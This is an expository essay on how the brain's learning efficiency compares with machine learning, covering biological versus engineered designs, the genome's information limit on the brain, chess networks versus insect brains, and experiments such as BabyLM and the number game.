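| ATP synthase | Energy efficiency | Nearly 100% | About 95% (electric motor) | 100% |
| Rod cell | Faintest signal detected | 1 photon | 1 photon | 1 photon |
| Triose phosphate isomerase | Rate with scarce material, per molar per second | Over 1e8 | No comparable figure | 1e8 to 1e10 |
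| Average enzyme | Same | 1e5 | No comparable figure | 1e8 to 1e10 |
| Photosynthesis | Sunlight stored as fuel | About 1% (crops) | About 10% (panels making hydrogen) | About 33% for a standard solar cell, before making fuel |
| Nerve fibre | Signal speed | 100 m/s | 2e8 m/s (cable) | 3e8 m/s |
| Flight | Kilogram-metres per joule | 1.4 to 3.0 (albatross) | 0.39 to 0.83 (747) | None fixed |
| Flight | Level speed | About 30 m/s (swift) | About 250 m/s (747) | None fixed |
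| Flight | Cargo | A few kilograms (eagle) | Over 100 tonnes (747 freighter) | None fixed |

### What separates the good designs from the poor ones

Age alone doesn't explain why some biological designs perform better than others. ATP synthase is ancient, but so is photosynthesis. The enzymes that act just before and after triose phosphate isomerase are also very old, yet they are much slower. Simplicity doesn't fully explain the difference either, because these enzymes are about as simple, each carrying out a single reaction.

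There is better evidence that a function's effect on survival matters, because the 30-fold difference between central and secondary metabolism comes from a large sample. Even so, plants are bad at photosynthesis, although they depend on it. They are often short of water or nutrients, and catching more light would then help very little.

The largest gaps seem to come from materials that cells can't use. No animal grows copper wire or jet engines. In the comments on *why yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, Yudkowsky argues that such gaps come from the way evolution searches. He knew of only three cases in which evolution had invented a freely rotating wheel, including ATP synthase and the tail that drives some bacteria. A wheel and its bearing are useless without each other, so both have to appear together. He thinks something similar explains why animals don't have diamond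 bones.

Other commenters replied that diamond would make a poor skeleton because it is brittle. On the usual scale of toughness, or resistance to cracking, bone scores about 2 to 4, and up to 20 in places as a crack spreads. Ordinary natural diamond scores 2, although one engineered form reaches 26.6. A physicist in the same discussion guessed that the best possible carbon composite would beat bone, teeth and spider silk by less than a factor of ten. Cells that lack the ideal material can therefore perform millions of times worse than engineered designs, as nerves do, or only slightly worse.

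### Problems with the comparison

Nine rows are too few to test four explanations, and they aren't a random sample. Triose phosphate isomerase, for example, is famous because it is extreme. AI Impacts chose its flying machines informally, and it calls its results weak evidence partly because no animal or machine in the study was optimized for energy efficiency alone.

The choice of measure can also reverse the result. Solar panels are better than leaves at storing sunlight, but a panel takes around a year to generate as much energy as was used to make it, while duckweed can double its mass in about two days. One commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* pointed out that people can invent any number of efficiency measures, such as brain-sized minds produced per year, and that the brain is far from the limit on many of them.

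Living things also have to grow, heal and reproduce. An albatross grows its body from the fish and squid it eats, replaces its own feathers and raises chicks, while a 747 does none of these things. Comparing their flight alone therefore makes evolution look worse at design than it is. But a learning machine wouldn't have to grow, heal or reproduce either, so these demands on living things don't reduce the room for improvement over the brain.

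Cotra used comparisons like these to adjust a forecast, drawing on a list by Christiano that compared artificial organs, cameras and computer chips with their biological counterparts. According to Scott Alexander (2022), she assumed that human-level AI would need ten times as much computation as the brain, or 1e16 FLOP/s. She also judged that DeepMind's StarCraft program used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain and was about as impressive. Alexander questioned what the two were equally impressive at.

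A fixed penalty of this kind is hard to justify, because the gap changes as engineers improve their designs. By AI Impacts' middle estimates, the albatross was about 50 times as efficient as the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, but less than 4 times as efficient as a 747.

### Where learning belongs

Yudkowsky groups the brain with the young, complicated designs. He notes that neurons are much older than the brain's software for general intelligence, and he expects that software to be less than 1% as efficient as the theoretical maximum. Cannell replies that cells are close to Pareto-optimal in their use of energy, meaning that they could hardly improve on one measure without doing worse on another. A slow enzyme need not waste energy on each reaction, so the slowness of the average enzyme doesn't contradict him.

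A biological system can perform poorly overall even when some of its parts are nearly optimal. The first step of photosynthesis is nearly perfect, but the whole process stores only 1% of the energy in sunlight. Similarly, the brain's learning algorithm could be mediocre even if its synapses are excellent.

The four explanations don't settle whether engineers could greatly improve on biological learning. If people use the same algorithm as other mammals with more neurons, as Cannell thinks, evolution had plenty of time to improve it. If general intelligence needed something new, evolution had less time. The rule for changing a single synapse may be simple, but the system that controls what is learned and when is complex. Learning where to find food directly affects survival, while learning physics hardly did until recently. Cells also have no known way to copy synaptic strengths from place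 to place, and nobody knows how much a better algorithm would depend on such copying.

The comparison leaves it very uncertain how much learning algorithms could improve on the brain. The factor could be less than ten, like the gap between the albatross and the 747, or at least 1,000, like the gap between the average enzyme and its limit. If learning resembled nerve conduction, the factor would be about three million. But these ratios measure speed or energy, and learning has no known limit comparable to the speed of light.

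### Chess and the honeybee

Christiano's comparison of chess programs with insect brains is closer to cognition than any of these cases. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives a rough limit of 50 million parameters, but more exact figures are now available. AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million parameters, according to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). *Chessformer* (2026) describes tournament networks with 191 and 195 million parameters for Leela, an open-source successor to AlphaZero.

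Parameters are not quite equivalent to synapses, though. These networks reuse most of their weights on each of the board's 64 squares, but a synapse acts in only one place, so a brain built on the same plan would need up to 64 synapses per parameter.

| Player | Parameters | Synapses needed without sharing |
|---|---|---|
| *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* | 6.3 million | 0.4 billion |
| AlphaZero | 27.6 million | 1.8 billion |
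| Leela's tournament networks | 191 to 195 million | About 12 billion |
| Honeybee's brain, for comparison | | About 1 billion |

By this count, AlphaZero's network is somewhat larger than a honeybee's brain. Even the smallest network in the table plays very well. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that it reached 3,251 Elo when it searched 100,000 times before each move. The best human players have never quite reached 2,900, although ratings from different pools of players are only roughly comparable. Without search, the same network scored 1,658, about the level of a club player.

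The search greatly increases the computation. One run of the network takes roughly 8e8 FLOP, so 100,000 runs take 8e13. At Carlsmith's central rate per synapse, that would take a honeybee's brain between two hours and a day, and a human brain less than a tenth of a second. Christiano's remark is therefore roughly right about the size of the network but misleading about how much computation it does. A bigger network needs less search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studied a Leela network called BT4 that plays at grandmaster level without search. If BT4 is about the same size as Leela's tournament networks, each move takes a few times 1e10 FLOP, which would take a honeybee's brain 2 to 24 seconds.

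All of these figures are tiny compared with the 1e14 synapses in a human brain. Chess once seemed to take all of a player's intelligence, but a machine can do it with at most a ten-thousandth as many connections as the brain has. People play chess with circuits that evolved for other purposes, such as seeing objects and guessing what others will do. Evolution didn't select for science either, so a brain designed for science might also be much smaller than ours.

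However, that would cover only the trained scientist. The evidence from chess about learning is more mixed. The small network trained for 2.5 days on eight GPUs. Even if each GPU performed 1e15 operations a second, the total would be less than 2e21 operations, or 0.2% of the computation in a human lifetime. But AlphaZero needed 44 million games. Someone who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000, so AlphaZero played roughly 400 times as many.

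A small brain is also less plausible for science than for chess. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can generate endless practice games by itself. A scientist has to decide what to measure, wait for results, and understand language, instruments and other people's work. Such broad ability seems to need a large system and can leave that system weak at any one game. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reported in April that its authors knew of no language model that had reached competition level at chess by reasoning in words.

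Christiano said it was fairly clear that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. Scientists have to know a lot, which is one reason to expect a big difference. At one byte per parameter, a Leela network takes up about 0.2 gigabytes. Byrnes first put the limit on what an adult brain stores at 10 gigabytes and later at 100, which are 50 and 500 times as large.

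## How much learning ability the genome can carry

The human brain grows from a genome of about 3 billion base pairs. Each base pair is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain's learning algorithm and all its inherited priors have to fit in that space, along with the instructions for the rest of the body.

### Too small for a wiring diagram

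The genome can't contain a list of the brain's connections. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, works out how long the list would be. In a brain of 1e11 neurons, naming the neuron at the far end of one synapse takes log₂(1e11), or about 37 bits. For 1e14 synapses:

1e14 × 37 bits = 3.7e15 bits, or about 460 terabytes

That is about 600,000 times the size of the genome. Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, calls the mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), estimate that the list for the cortex alone would take about 260 terabytes. Even if every neuron connected only to neurons among its 100,000 nearest, each synapse would take 17 bits and the whole list about 200 terabytes. A small animal such as the worm *C. elegans* doesn't have this problem. A table of which of its 302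 neurons connect to which takes 302², or about 91,000 bits, and its genome holds about 200 million.

For a large brain, the genome has to contain rules for building circuits instead. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Other rules use chemical markers, so that a growing nerve fibre connects to cells with the right molecules on their surface. Zador also mentions a different kind of rule, which is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. That rule is far shorter than a description of the network, because practice games supply the remaining information. A learning algorithm can save space in the genome in the same way, by getting information from experience.

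Only part of the genome concerns the brain. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimates that the genome comes to 23 megabytes once repeated sequences are removed. Comparisons between mammals suggest that natural selection preserves about a tenth of the human genome, or 75 megabytes. The protein-coding parts of our roughly 20,000 genes come to about 8 megabytes, and many of those proteins do routine work in every cell. A reasonable guess for the brain's share is therefore a few megabytes to a few tens of megabytes. Worden's speed limit for evolution, at a tenth of a bit per generation, would allow just over one megabyte in half a billion years.

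A brain also needs an egg cell, a womb and the laws of physics. Those laws are unlikely to contain much that is specific to the brain's learning algorithm, although one contributor to the online discussion *The DNA can give us an upper bound on the information needed* raises the possibility that constants of physics contain part of the brain's design. Physics does determine some of how a brain develops, since proteins fold without instructions for each atom. But the same physics applies to every other organ and organism, and natural selection couldn't adjust it to improve learning.

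### Evolution as an outer loop

Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from inherited wiring rather than clever learning. Colts can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* cites an experiment in which researchers blocked all neural activity in developing fish. As soon as the activity returned, the fish could swim and respond to what they saw, although they had had no chance to practise.

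Zador describes two nested loops. In the outer loop, evolution changes genomes over many generations. In the inner loop, each animal learns during its own life. Training an artificial network from random weights has to replace both loops, so Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as "supervised learning". On this view, comparing a training run with one childhood leaves out evolution, which supplied most of the data that shaped the child.

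A species that is 98% competent at birth will outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, if both end up equally good. Learning helps when conditions vary. A fruit-eating animal could inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are. Many abilities combine inheritance and learning. Rat pups form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, which suggests that they inherit the ability to make maps but must learn what goes on them.

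The argument is weakest for humans. In an article from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, Zador says that humans spend at least ten times as long learning as other animals, although he thinks we inherit circuits primed for language.

### Generating a large network from a small one

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether a short set of rules can produce a competent network. They used a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a large network, which then did a task. Every neuron in the large network has a label, a string of ten or so bits. The genomic network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. It has far fewer parameters than the large network has connections, so it can't store each connection's strength separately and has to capture patterns in them.

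The large network first trains on the task for a while. The genomic network then learns to approximate the resulting weights, and this approximation becomes the large network's next starting point. For the two image tasks below, the researchers repeated this 500 times, then tested the generated network on new images before training it further. Guessing would score 10% on either task.

| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Correct before training | Correct with ordinary full training |
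|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 1.37 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |
| Small colour photographs | 1.37 million | 361 times | 56% | 89% |

A network that played the video game BeamRider kept nearly all of its trained skill when compressed about 3,500-fold. A much smaller network, which made a simulated cheetah run, started close to its trained level when compressed 4.9-fold.

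On the photographs, a compressed network followed the same learning curve as a random one but started further along it, so the good start didn't make it learn faster. The inheritance helped more when a new task resembled the old one. A network already trained on the photographs learned to read pictures of house numbers in one pass through the set, while a random network needed about 20. The genomic version did equally well while passing on 92 times fewer numbers.

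Compression sometimes improved what the network passed on. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, which detects simple features, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the uncompressed version. Cheetahs with uncompressed networks often learned to tumble or slide on their backs, while those with compressed networks ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. But an inherited prior can be a handicap when the new task is too different. Inheriting the last two layers of the photograph network slowed learning, and a network primed for digits learned to recognize clothes more slowly than a random one.

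How much a network can be compressed depends on what information the designer supplies outside the compressed description. *Complex Computation from Developmental Priors* (Barabási and Beynon, 2021) made each neuron's "genes" depend on its position on a grid. The network reached over 80% accuracy on the digits with about 4,000-fold compression, which leaves only about 150 numbers. Those numbers don't include which pixels are neighbours, because the grid supplies that information. In an embryo, chemical gradients provide similar information about where cells are.

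Compression saves even more when circuits repeat. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built a chain of identical modules that keeps track of a sequence of bits. Training the links between modules directly takes more parameters for every module added. A small network that generated the links needed almost the same number of parameters however long the chain was, because it could use similar links throughout. This saving depends on the modules having similar jobs, as patches of the visual cortex do.

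### Random wiring by cell type

In Shuvaev and colleagues' model, one genome always builds the same network. Lachi and colleagues tried a looser rule, in which the genome sorts neurons into types and records only the average strength and spread of the connections between each pair of types. Each individual's connections are then drawn at random from those statistics. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes earlier work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who evolved similar connection probabilities and produced networks with some inborn control of movement.

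On digits and photographs, the fixed rule did better at low compression and the random one did better at high compression. Large brains need very high compression, so this suggests that imprecise wiring may suit them. Lachi and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk. Without compression, meaning with as many cell types as neurons in each hidden layer, its inborn performance was about 75% of an ordinary trained network's. Performance fell slowly as they reduced the number of types to about 16, and quickly below that. Individuals from the same genome differed widely, and some coped better than others when given longer legs.

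These experiments show that a short description can be enough for skilled behaviour at birth, so the genome's size doesn't prove that people inherit little. They are much weaker evidence of how brains do it. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their method writes learned weights back into the genome, which real evolution can't do. Artificial networks are also so redundant that engineers can often delete 90% of their connections with little loss. None of the experiments evolved a new learning rule, which Shuvaev and colleagues suggest as a possible extension.

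### How much a few megabytes could save

If inherited priors explain why people learn from so little data, the brain's learning rule may be quite ordinary, and an AI would have to get equally good priors from somewhere else. One objection is that the genome has little room for them. Suppose 5 megabytes of it, or 4e7 bits, concern the brain. If those bits were just a store of facts, a child could take in the same amount in about ten weeks of waking life, at the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister calculate for human behaviour.

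But a prior about structure can save far more data than its length suggests. In the noiseless puzzle of the 1,000 switches and the lamp, a learner that solves equations needs about 1,000 examples to find the secret subset. Telling it in one sentence that only one switch matters cuts this by 99%, to about ten, because each example then rules out about half of the remaining switches. Weight sharing, which takes only a few lines of code, has a similar effect in image recognition.

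Solomonoff's theorem limits how much such a hint can help an ideal learner. That learner already gives some weight to every short rule, including "only one switch matters", so lacking the hint adds at most about the hint's length to its total log loss. A short prior saves a huge amount of data only for a learner that would otherwise give the rule little or no weight. So if 5 megabytes of priors explain most of human data efficiency, a good enough learner could discover equivalent priors from a modest amount of data, although the search might take an impossible amount of computation.

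In the house-number experiment, the genomic network had 14,958 parameters, or about 60 kilobytes at standard precision, and it cut training from 20 passes through the photographs to one. This mostly saved practice and computation, because even the random network had seen every picture by the end of its first pass. Creating the inheritance also took about 5,000 passes, which is worthwhile only if many learners share the result, as the members of a species do.

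Priors about faces or grammar can't directly explain how people learn things that are new to the species. Byrnes points out, for example, that a person can get better at operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within a few hours. But this isn't clear evidence for a superior learning rule, because an adult brings decades of earlier learning to the task.

Machines could also avoid the bottleneck. A baby has to start from the genome, but a program can start from a complete copy of a trained network, however large. Zador thinks the bottleneck may be useful because it forces evolution to keep only what generalizes. The cheetah experiment supports this idea, but the clothes experiment doesn't. An engineer could try starting from either a compressed network or a full copy and use whichever worked better, so machines could have a large advantage in their priors even if the brain's learning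 rule were hard to beat.

### Whether a compact algorithm is easy to find

Byrnes uses the genome's small size to argue that the brain's algorithm must be fairly simple. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he adds that little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, and that humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. He infers that a small team could build something similar. He expects that once a brain-like AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of further research.

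The first part of this argument is sound. Five megabytes is about 125,000 lines of code at 40 characters a line, and even 75 megabytes is about 2 million lines, within the range of ordinary software projects. But a short program can be very hard to find, as Levin search shows. The genome is free to download, for example, but nobody has worked out the brain's learning algorithm from it.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay similarly argued that a 30-page guide could explain the core of language models, but that researchers still needed many years to bring them to their present level. The commenter also expects weaker versions of any new method to come first. These might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts, and companies would run them on large clusters well before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

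Byrnes could fairly answer that his estimate of 30 person-years doesn't include finding the basic algorithm, which he thought in 2025 would probably take 5 to 25 years. He expects some 100,000 neuroscience papers to supply the details quickly after that. He may be right, but the size of the genome does little to support this forecast about research. Compactness is also poor evidence of how good the brain's algorithm is, because both excellent and mediocre learning algorithms can be short.

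### Whether the cortex runs one algorithm

Byrnes's case is stronger if most of the brain uses one general learning method. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in January 2026), he proposes that over 90% of the human brain is useless until it learns. This part includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum (a region beneath the cortex), but not the brainstem and the hypothalamus, which work from birth. The cortex would still inherit a learning rule, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each area learns.

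He also thinks that every part of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm. Most of the cortex has six layers of cells and some older parts have three, with a gradual transition between them. A single algorithm could vary smoothly like this and still work at every stage, whereas two unrelated algorithms have no series of useful programs between them. The same type of artificial network can learn to produce text, images or robot movements, depending on its training data. Zador likewise notes that the visual and auditory areas have quite similar wiring, though each has its own peculiarities.

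The psychologist Steven Pinker and other critics of this view think that evolution gave the mind many specialized parts. Areas of the cortex do differ in cell types, thickness and connections, and one map distinguishes 180 areas. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first encounter them, and people who lose a particular patch of cortex permanently lose some of their ability to recognize faces. Both findings are compatible with Byrnes's theory. The brainstem has its own visual circuits, which could produce the early preference, and the patch might have learned about faces during childhood. Byrnes accepts that the areas differ, but compares the differences to different settings of one algorithm.

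Studies of newborns should help settle this, but they are hard to interpret. Byrnes cites a 2023 review by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth. But by three months, a baby has already had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn. Researchers have also argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, or just respond as they would to flashing lights or music.

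Byrnes also argues that cells receiving random mixtures of inputs can't use them without learning. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that seem to mix their inputs partly at random, and genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in a similar structure. Lachi and colleagues' results weaken this argument a little, because their randomly wired networks worked without any learning. But the genome in their model set the average connection for each cell type, and the granule cells may have no such useful average.

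The genome could hold wiring rules for specialized cortical areas about as easily as for a uniform cortex, so its size doesn't settle the dispute. Giving each of the 180 areas its own 10 kilobytes of rules would take only 1.8 megabytes.

If Byrnes is right, the colts in Zador's examples are mostly evidence about the brainstem, and spiders have no cortex. Inherited circuits could still help the cortex learn by evaluating its attempts. Byrnes imagines a bird that inherits a sense of what a good song sounds like but no instructions for singing, so it has to find the right movements by trial and error. Such a circuit could take up very little of the genome and greatly reduce the data needed for learning. We inherit no such circuit for physics, so someone who learns it quickly must be relying on earlier learning, on the cortex's own algorithm, or on very general priors, such as that patterns recur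 and that things are made of smaller things.

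## Experiments that give people and machines the same learning problem

An ideal comparison of the brain's learning algorithm with a machine's would give both the same priors and data. No experiment can do that, because even newborns have inherited priors, and adult volunteers have decades of experience. Researchers instead hold one factor fixed, usually the amount of data, and let the others vary.

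### English from a child's share of words

Estimates of how many words a child hears by age five range from 6 million to 60 million, while large language models train on trillions. In BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, researchers train a language model on at most 10 million words or, in a separate track, at most 100 million, which is about as many as a young teenager has heard. The organizers provide texts that include parents' conversations with children, film subtitles and children's books, but entrants may choose their own.

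The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences like "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best entry scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. An individual adult scores about 90%, and the majority vote of a group of adults scores 96%. Wilcox (2025) concludes from the first round that a human-sized amount of text is enough to learn solid grammar, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning.

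BLiMP is a poor measure of data efficiency, however, because training on far more text hardly changes the score. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries scored about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that had trained on trillions of words, 10,000 times as much text. Other tests separate the learners better. The small models did worse than both Llama and people on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing on a test of basic world knowledge. A paper at the same workshop found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at judging whether a speaker was being relevant and informative.

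BabyLM limits how many words of text a model can learn from, but the model can read the same text more than once. The 2025 rules allowed ten passes, so a model could process a billion words. A child who hears 10 million words a year would need a century to hear that many. The first two rounds had no limit on passes, and in 2024 more passes improved the scores. The organizers allowed repetition because they assumed that people can also go back over what they remember. Bazin and colleagues object that the organizers don't justify this assumption. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the rules don't limit computation (FLOP) either, although in 2025 the two main text-only tracks showed no strong link between computation and score.

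Entrants can also choose the content of the text. The 2024 winner, which has the best BLiMP scores, took a third of its words from textbook-style material written by another AI. That AI had been trained on far more than 100 million words, so some of what it had learned may have passed to the smaller model. Only about 10% of the winner's text was speech to children. This doesn't seem to have hurt its performance, since small models trained on 4.3 million words of either conversations with children or Wikipedia score the same on BLiMP. Bazin and colleagues take the equal scores as a sign that the models learn differently from children.

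The models are also much smaller than the brain. One of the standard models for the 100-million-word track has about 120 million parameters, and the brain has nearly a million times as many synapses. In van Rossum and Pache's simulations, larger networks needed fewer examples, so some of a child's advantage could come from size. But engineers can't simply match the brain's size, because a huge network trained on so little text by the usual methods tends to overfit.

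### Rules that children rarely hear

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky began to argue that children couldn't work out certain rules of grammar from the sentences they hear, so they must inherit some knowledge specific to language. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models without such knowledge could learn four of these rules.

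One rule, called binding, explains why "The boy said the girl likes herself" is grammatical but "The boy said the girl likes himself" is not. A learner that only checks whether the sentence mentions a boy would accept both. Sentences that distinguish binding from this check make up less than 0.1% of the training text, and the researchers removed even those from some of the training sets, along with the direct evidence for the other rules. After training on 10 million words of the filtered text, the models still beat chance on all four rules, though only barely on binding.

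| Rule | A sentence the learner should reject | Model, 10 million words | Model, 100 million words | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | "The boy said the girl likes himself" | 53% | 73% | 58% at 4, 89% at 6 |
| Yes/no questions | "Did the man who read the book will leave?" | 56% | 52% | 38% at 3 to 4, 80% at about 5 |
| Islands (parts of a sentence that a question can't ask about) | "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" | 68% | 82% | 55% to 67% at about 3, 78% to 93% at 4 to 5 |
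| "Wanna" | "Who do you wanna laugh?" | 78% | 92% | Like adults by about 4 |

In Yang and colleagues' figures, the small models' accuracy on binding rose from 53% to 58%, 65% and 73% as the text grew to 100 million words. They write that the models level off at about 75%. Accuracy was still rising at 100 million words, but GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with the same design, reached only 78% after training on 40 gigabytes of web text, roughly 7 billion words. On yes/no questions, the small models never did much better than guessing. GPT-2 scored 79%, about the same as five-year-olds, who have heard at most 60 million words. If the scores were comparable, the children would have needed less than a hundredth as many words.

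The children's and models' results are only loosely comparable, as the researchers warn. The children produced sentences or acted them out, while the models compared pairs, and a child can fail for reasons unrelated to grammar. The experiment also can't show whether children learn faster because of inherited priors, a better learning algorithm, or everything they see and do while people talk to them. But it somewhat weakens Chomsky's argument, because models without built-in grammar learned something about all four rules without direct evidence. With enough training, such models can learn the rules well. GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every part of the test.

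### Pictures, feedback and one child's camera

A child who hears "ball" can often see the ball, and can ask for it and get an answer. The BabyLM competition has tried to give models similar help. In one track, models trained on pictures with captions. In another, they wrote text and a larger model corrected or scored it. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), no entry that used pictures beat the organizers' own models, and no entry that used feedback beat the best models trained only on text. These failures may be due more to poor methods than to useless data. Yang and colleagues note, however, that blind children also learn language, so sight can't be essential. The 2026 round folds both tracks into the main competition and adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

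*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Wai Keen Vong and colleagues, 2024) used much more realistic data. Its model learned from 61 hours of video that a baby in Australia recorded with a head-mounted camera between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and from transcripts of what people said. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking hours. The model learned which words went with which scenes, and was then tested on choosing which of four pictures matched a word. It was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

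The model therefore learned the meanings of some common words without inherited knowledge of objects or language. But the test covered only 22 concepts, all of them visible, while a typical two-year-old says several hundred words of many kinds. The child also had 100 times as much experience as the camera recorded, and the researchers could train the model on the same 61 hours as often as they liked, so the results don't show whether the child or the model learned more per hour of experience.

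### Adding priors to a machine

If children learn quickly because of their priors, machines with better priors should also need less text. Yang and colleagues tested three priors on models that learned from 10 million words. One model was trained on nested brackets before any English, another was guided by each sentence's grammatical structure, and a third gave more weight to recent words early in training, like a child with a short memory. The structural guidance and the focus on recent words improved general grammar scores, but none of the priors helped consistently with the four difficult rules.

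*Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of practice material. The researchers trained small networks on piano music, artificial grammars, protein sequences, random numbers, or patterns that spread along a row of cells by simple rules. They then trained the networks on English, Dutch and Chinese and measured how well each predicted the next token. Networks that had practised on the best material, which included music and the artificial grammars, needed about 60% as many tokens as a network that started from random weights to predict text equally well. That figure includes the practice tokens, so the saving in real text was more than 40%.

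The saving did not carry over to other language tests, where practice changed the average score by only about one percentage point. Practising on English Wikipedia helped much more than practising on any of the artificial material. Even practising on random numbers slightly improved text prediction, which suggests that some of the benefit came from better-adjusted starting weights and had little to do with the structure of language.

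In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) went further and trained a network entirely on invented "languages". Each was the output of a small random program with 8 to 32 parts that influenced one another, some changing at every step and others more slowly. The network was trained on 150 billion bytes and never on the same language twice, so memorizing a language didn't help. To predict the next byte, it had to infer from the earlier bytes what kind of program was producing them. The best possible predictor for this task would apply Solomonoff's method to a much smaller family of programs.

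The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network real Wikipedia articles in six languages. A predictor that gives every byte value equal probability needs 8 bits per byte. After a million bytes, the network needed between 0.9 and 2.4, depending partly on how many bytes each script uses per character. In English, a million bytes is about 200,000 words, which a child hears in roughly one to nine weeks. The network processed the text only once, while BabyLM entries can go through theirs ten times.

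This is an impressive use of a prior, but it is hard to say how much less real text the network needed because of it. The closest comparison is with file compressors, which also learn patterns as they read. On computer code, the network needed 1.54 bits per byte and the best of three compressors needed 1.82. On English, it is not fluent and still predicts less well than ordinary language models that have read trillions of words. After a million binary digits of pi, it still predicted them no better than chance, whereas Solomonoff induction would soon predict them almost perfectly because a short program can produce them.

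The 150 billion bytes of practice prepare the network to learn language, as evolution prepares a child. The practice takes a lot of computation but uses no real language, and the same trained network can then be used for any language. If a better family of invented languages reduced the amount of real language needed by much more, a machine could match a child's data efficiency without a better rule for changing its weights.

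### Concepts from a single example

People can learn some concepts from one example. In the number game, a player sees one or more numbers between 1 and 100 that follow an unknown rule, then judges which other numbers also belong. When shown only the number 15, people think that nearby numbers and other multiples of 5 might belong.

A Bayesian model of the game starts with a list of possible concepts, each with a prior probability. Some are rules, such as "even numbers", and others are ranges, such as "20 to 30". It then favours the smaller concepts that fit, because a small concept is more likely to produce those particular examples. Suppose the examples are 2 and 8. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two from 2 to 64, so if each example is a random draw:

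support for "powers of two" over "even numbers" = (50 ÷ 6)² ≈ 69

Even if the prior made "even numbers" ten times as likely as "powers of two", "powers of two" would still end up about seven times as probable. Finally, the model averages over all the concepts instead of choosing one.

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared people, a Bayesian model and OpenAI's o1-mini on 255 sets of examples. On a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1, the Bayesian model's answers were 0.36 from people's and 0.56 from o1-mini's. The difference was largest with only one example. Given just the number 15, o1-mini mostly accepted 15 and nothing else. With four examples, o1-mini was about as close to the Bayesian model as people were.

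A simpler model that ignores priors and picks the concept that fits best matched o1-mini better. For a single 15, the best fit is "only 15", because that concept could have produced no other number, while "multiples of 5" could have produced any of 20 numbers. Without a prior that makes "only 15" unlikely, the learner never generalizes.

This is good evidence that o1-mini answered differently from people, but weaker evidence that it learned less. The study measured how closely its answers matched people's, not how often they agreed with the rule that generated the examples. The instructions also encouraged a direct yes or no, and a cautious player could reasonably say no to any number when one example wasn't enough to tell whether it fit the rule. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model generalized less well than o1-mini. All four models date from 2024, and AI has improved so much since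 then that their results are a poor guide to current systems.

### Games with the familiar parts hidden

An adult who picks up a new video game already knows that ladders are for climbing and spikes hurt. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey et al., 2018) measured how much this knowledge helps. The researchers built a simple game and then hid familiar cues, for instance by replacing recognizable objects with plain blocks or making it hard to see where an object ended. People took about two minutes to finish the original and more than 20 minutes to finish some altered versions, although the underlying task was the same.

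So priors can account for at least a factor of ten in how quickly people learn a game. They may account for more, because players of the altered versions still knew, for example, that a game has a goal and that keys move something on the screen. The experiment doesn't separate inherited priors from learned ones. The altered games may also have been harder to see and remember, which would slow down a player with any priors.

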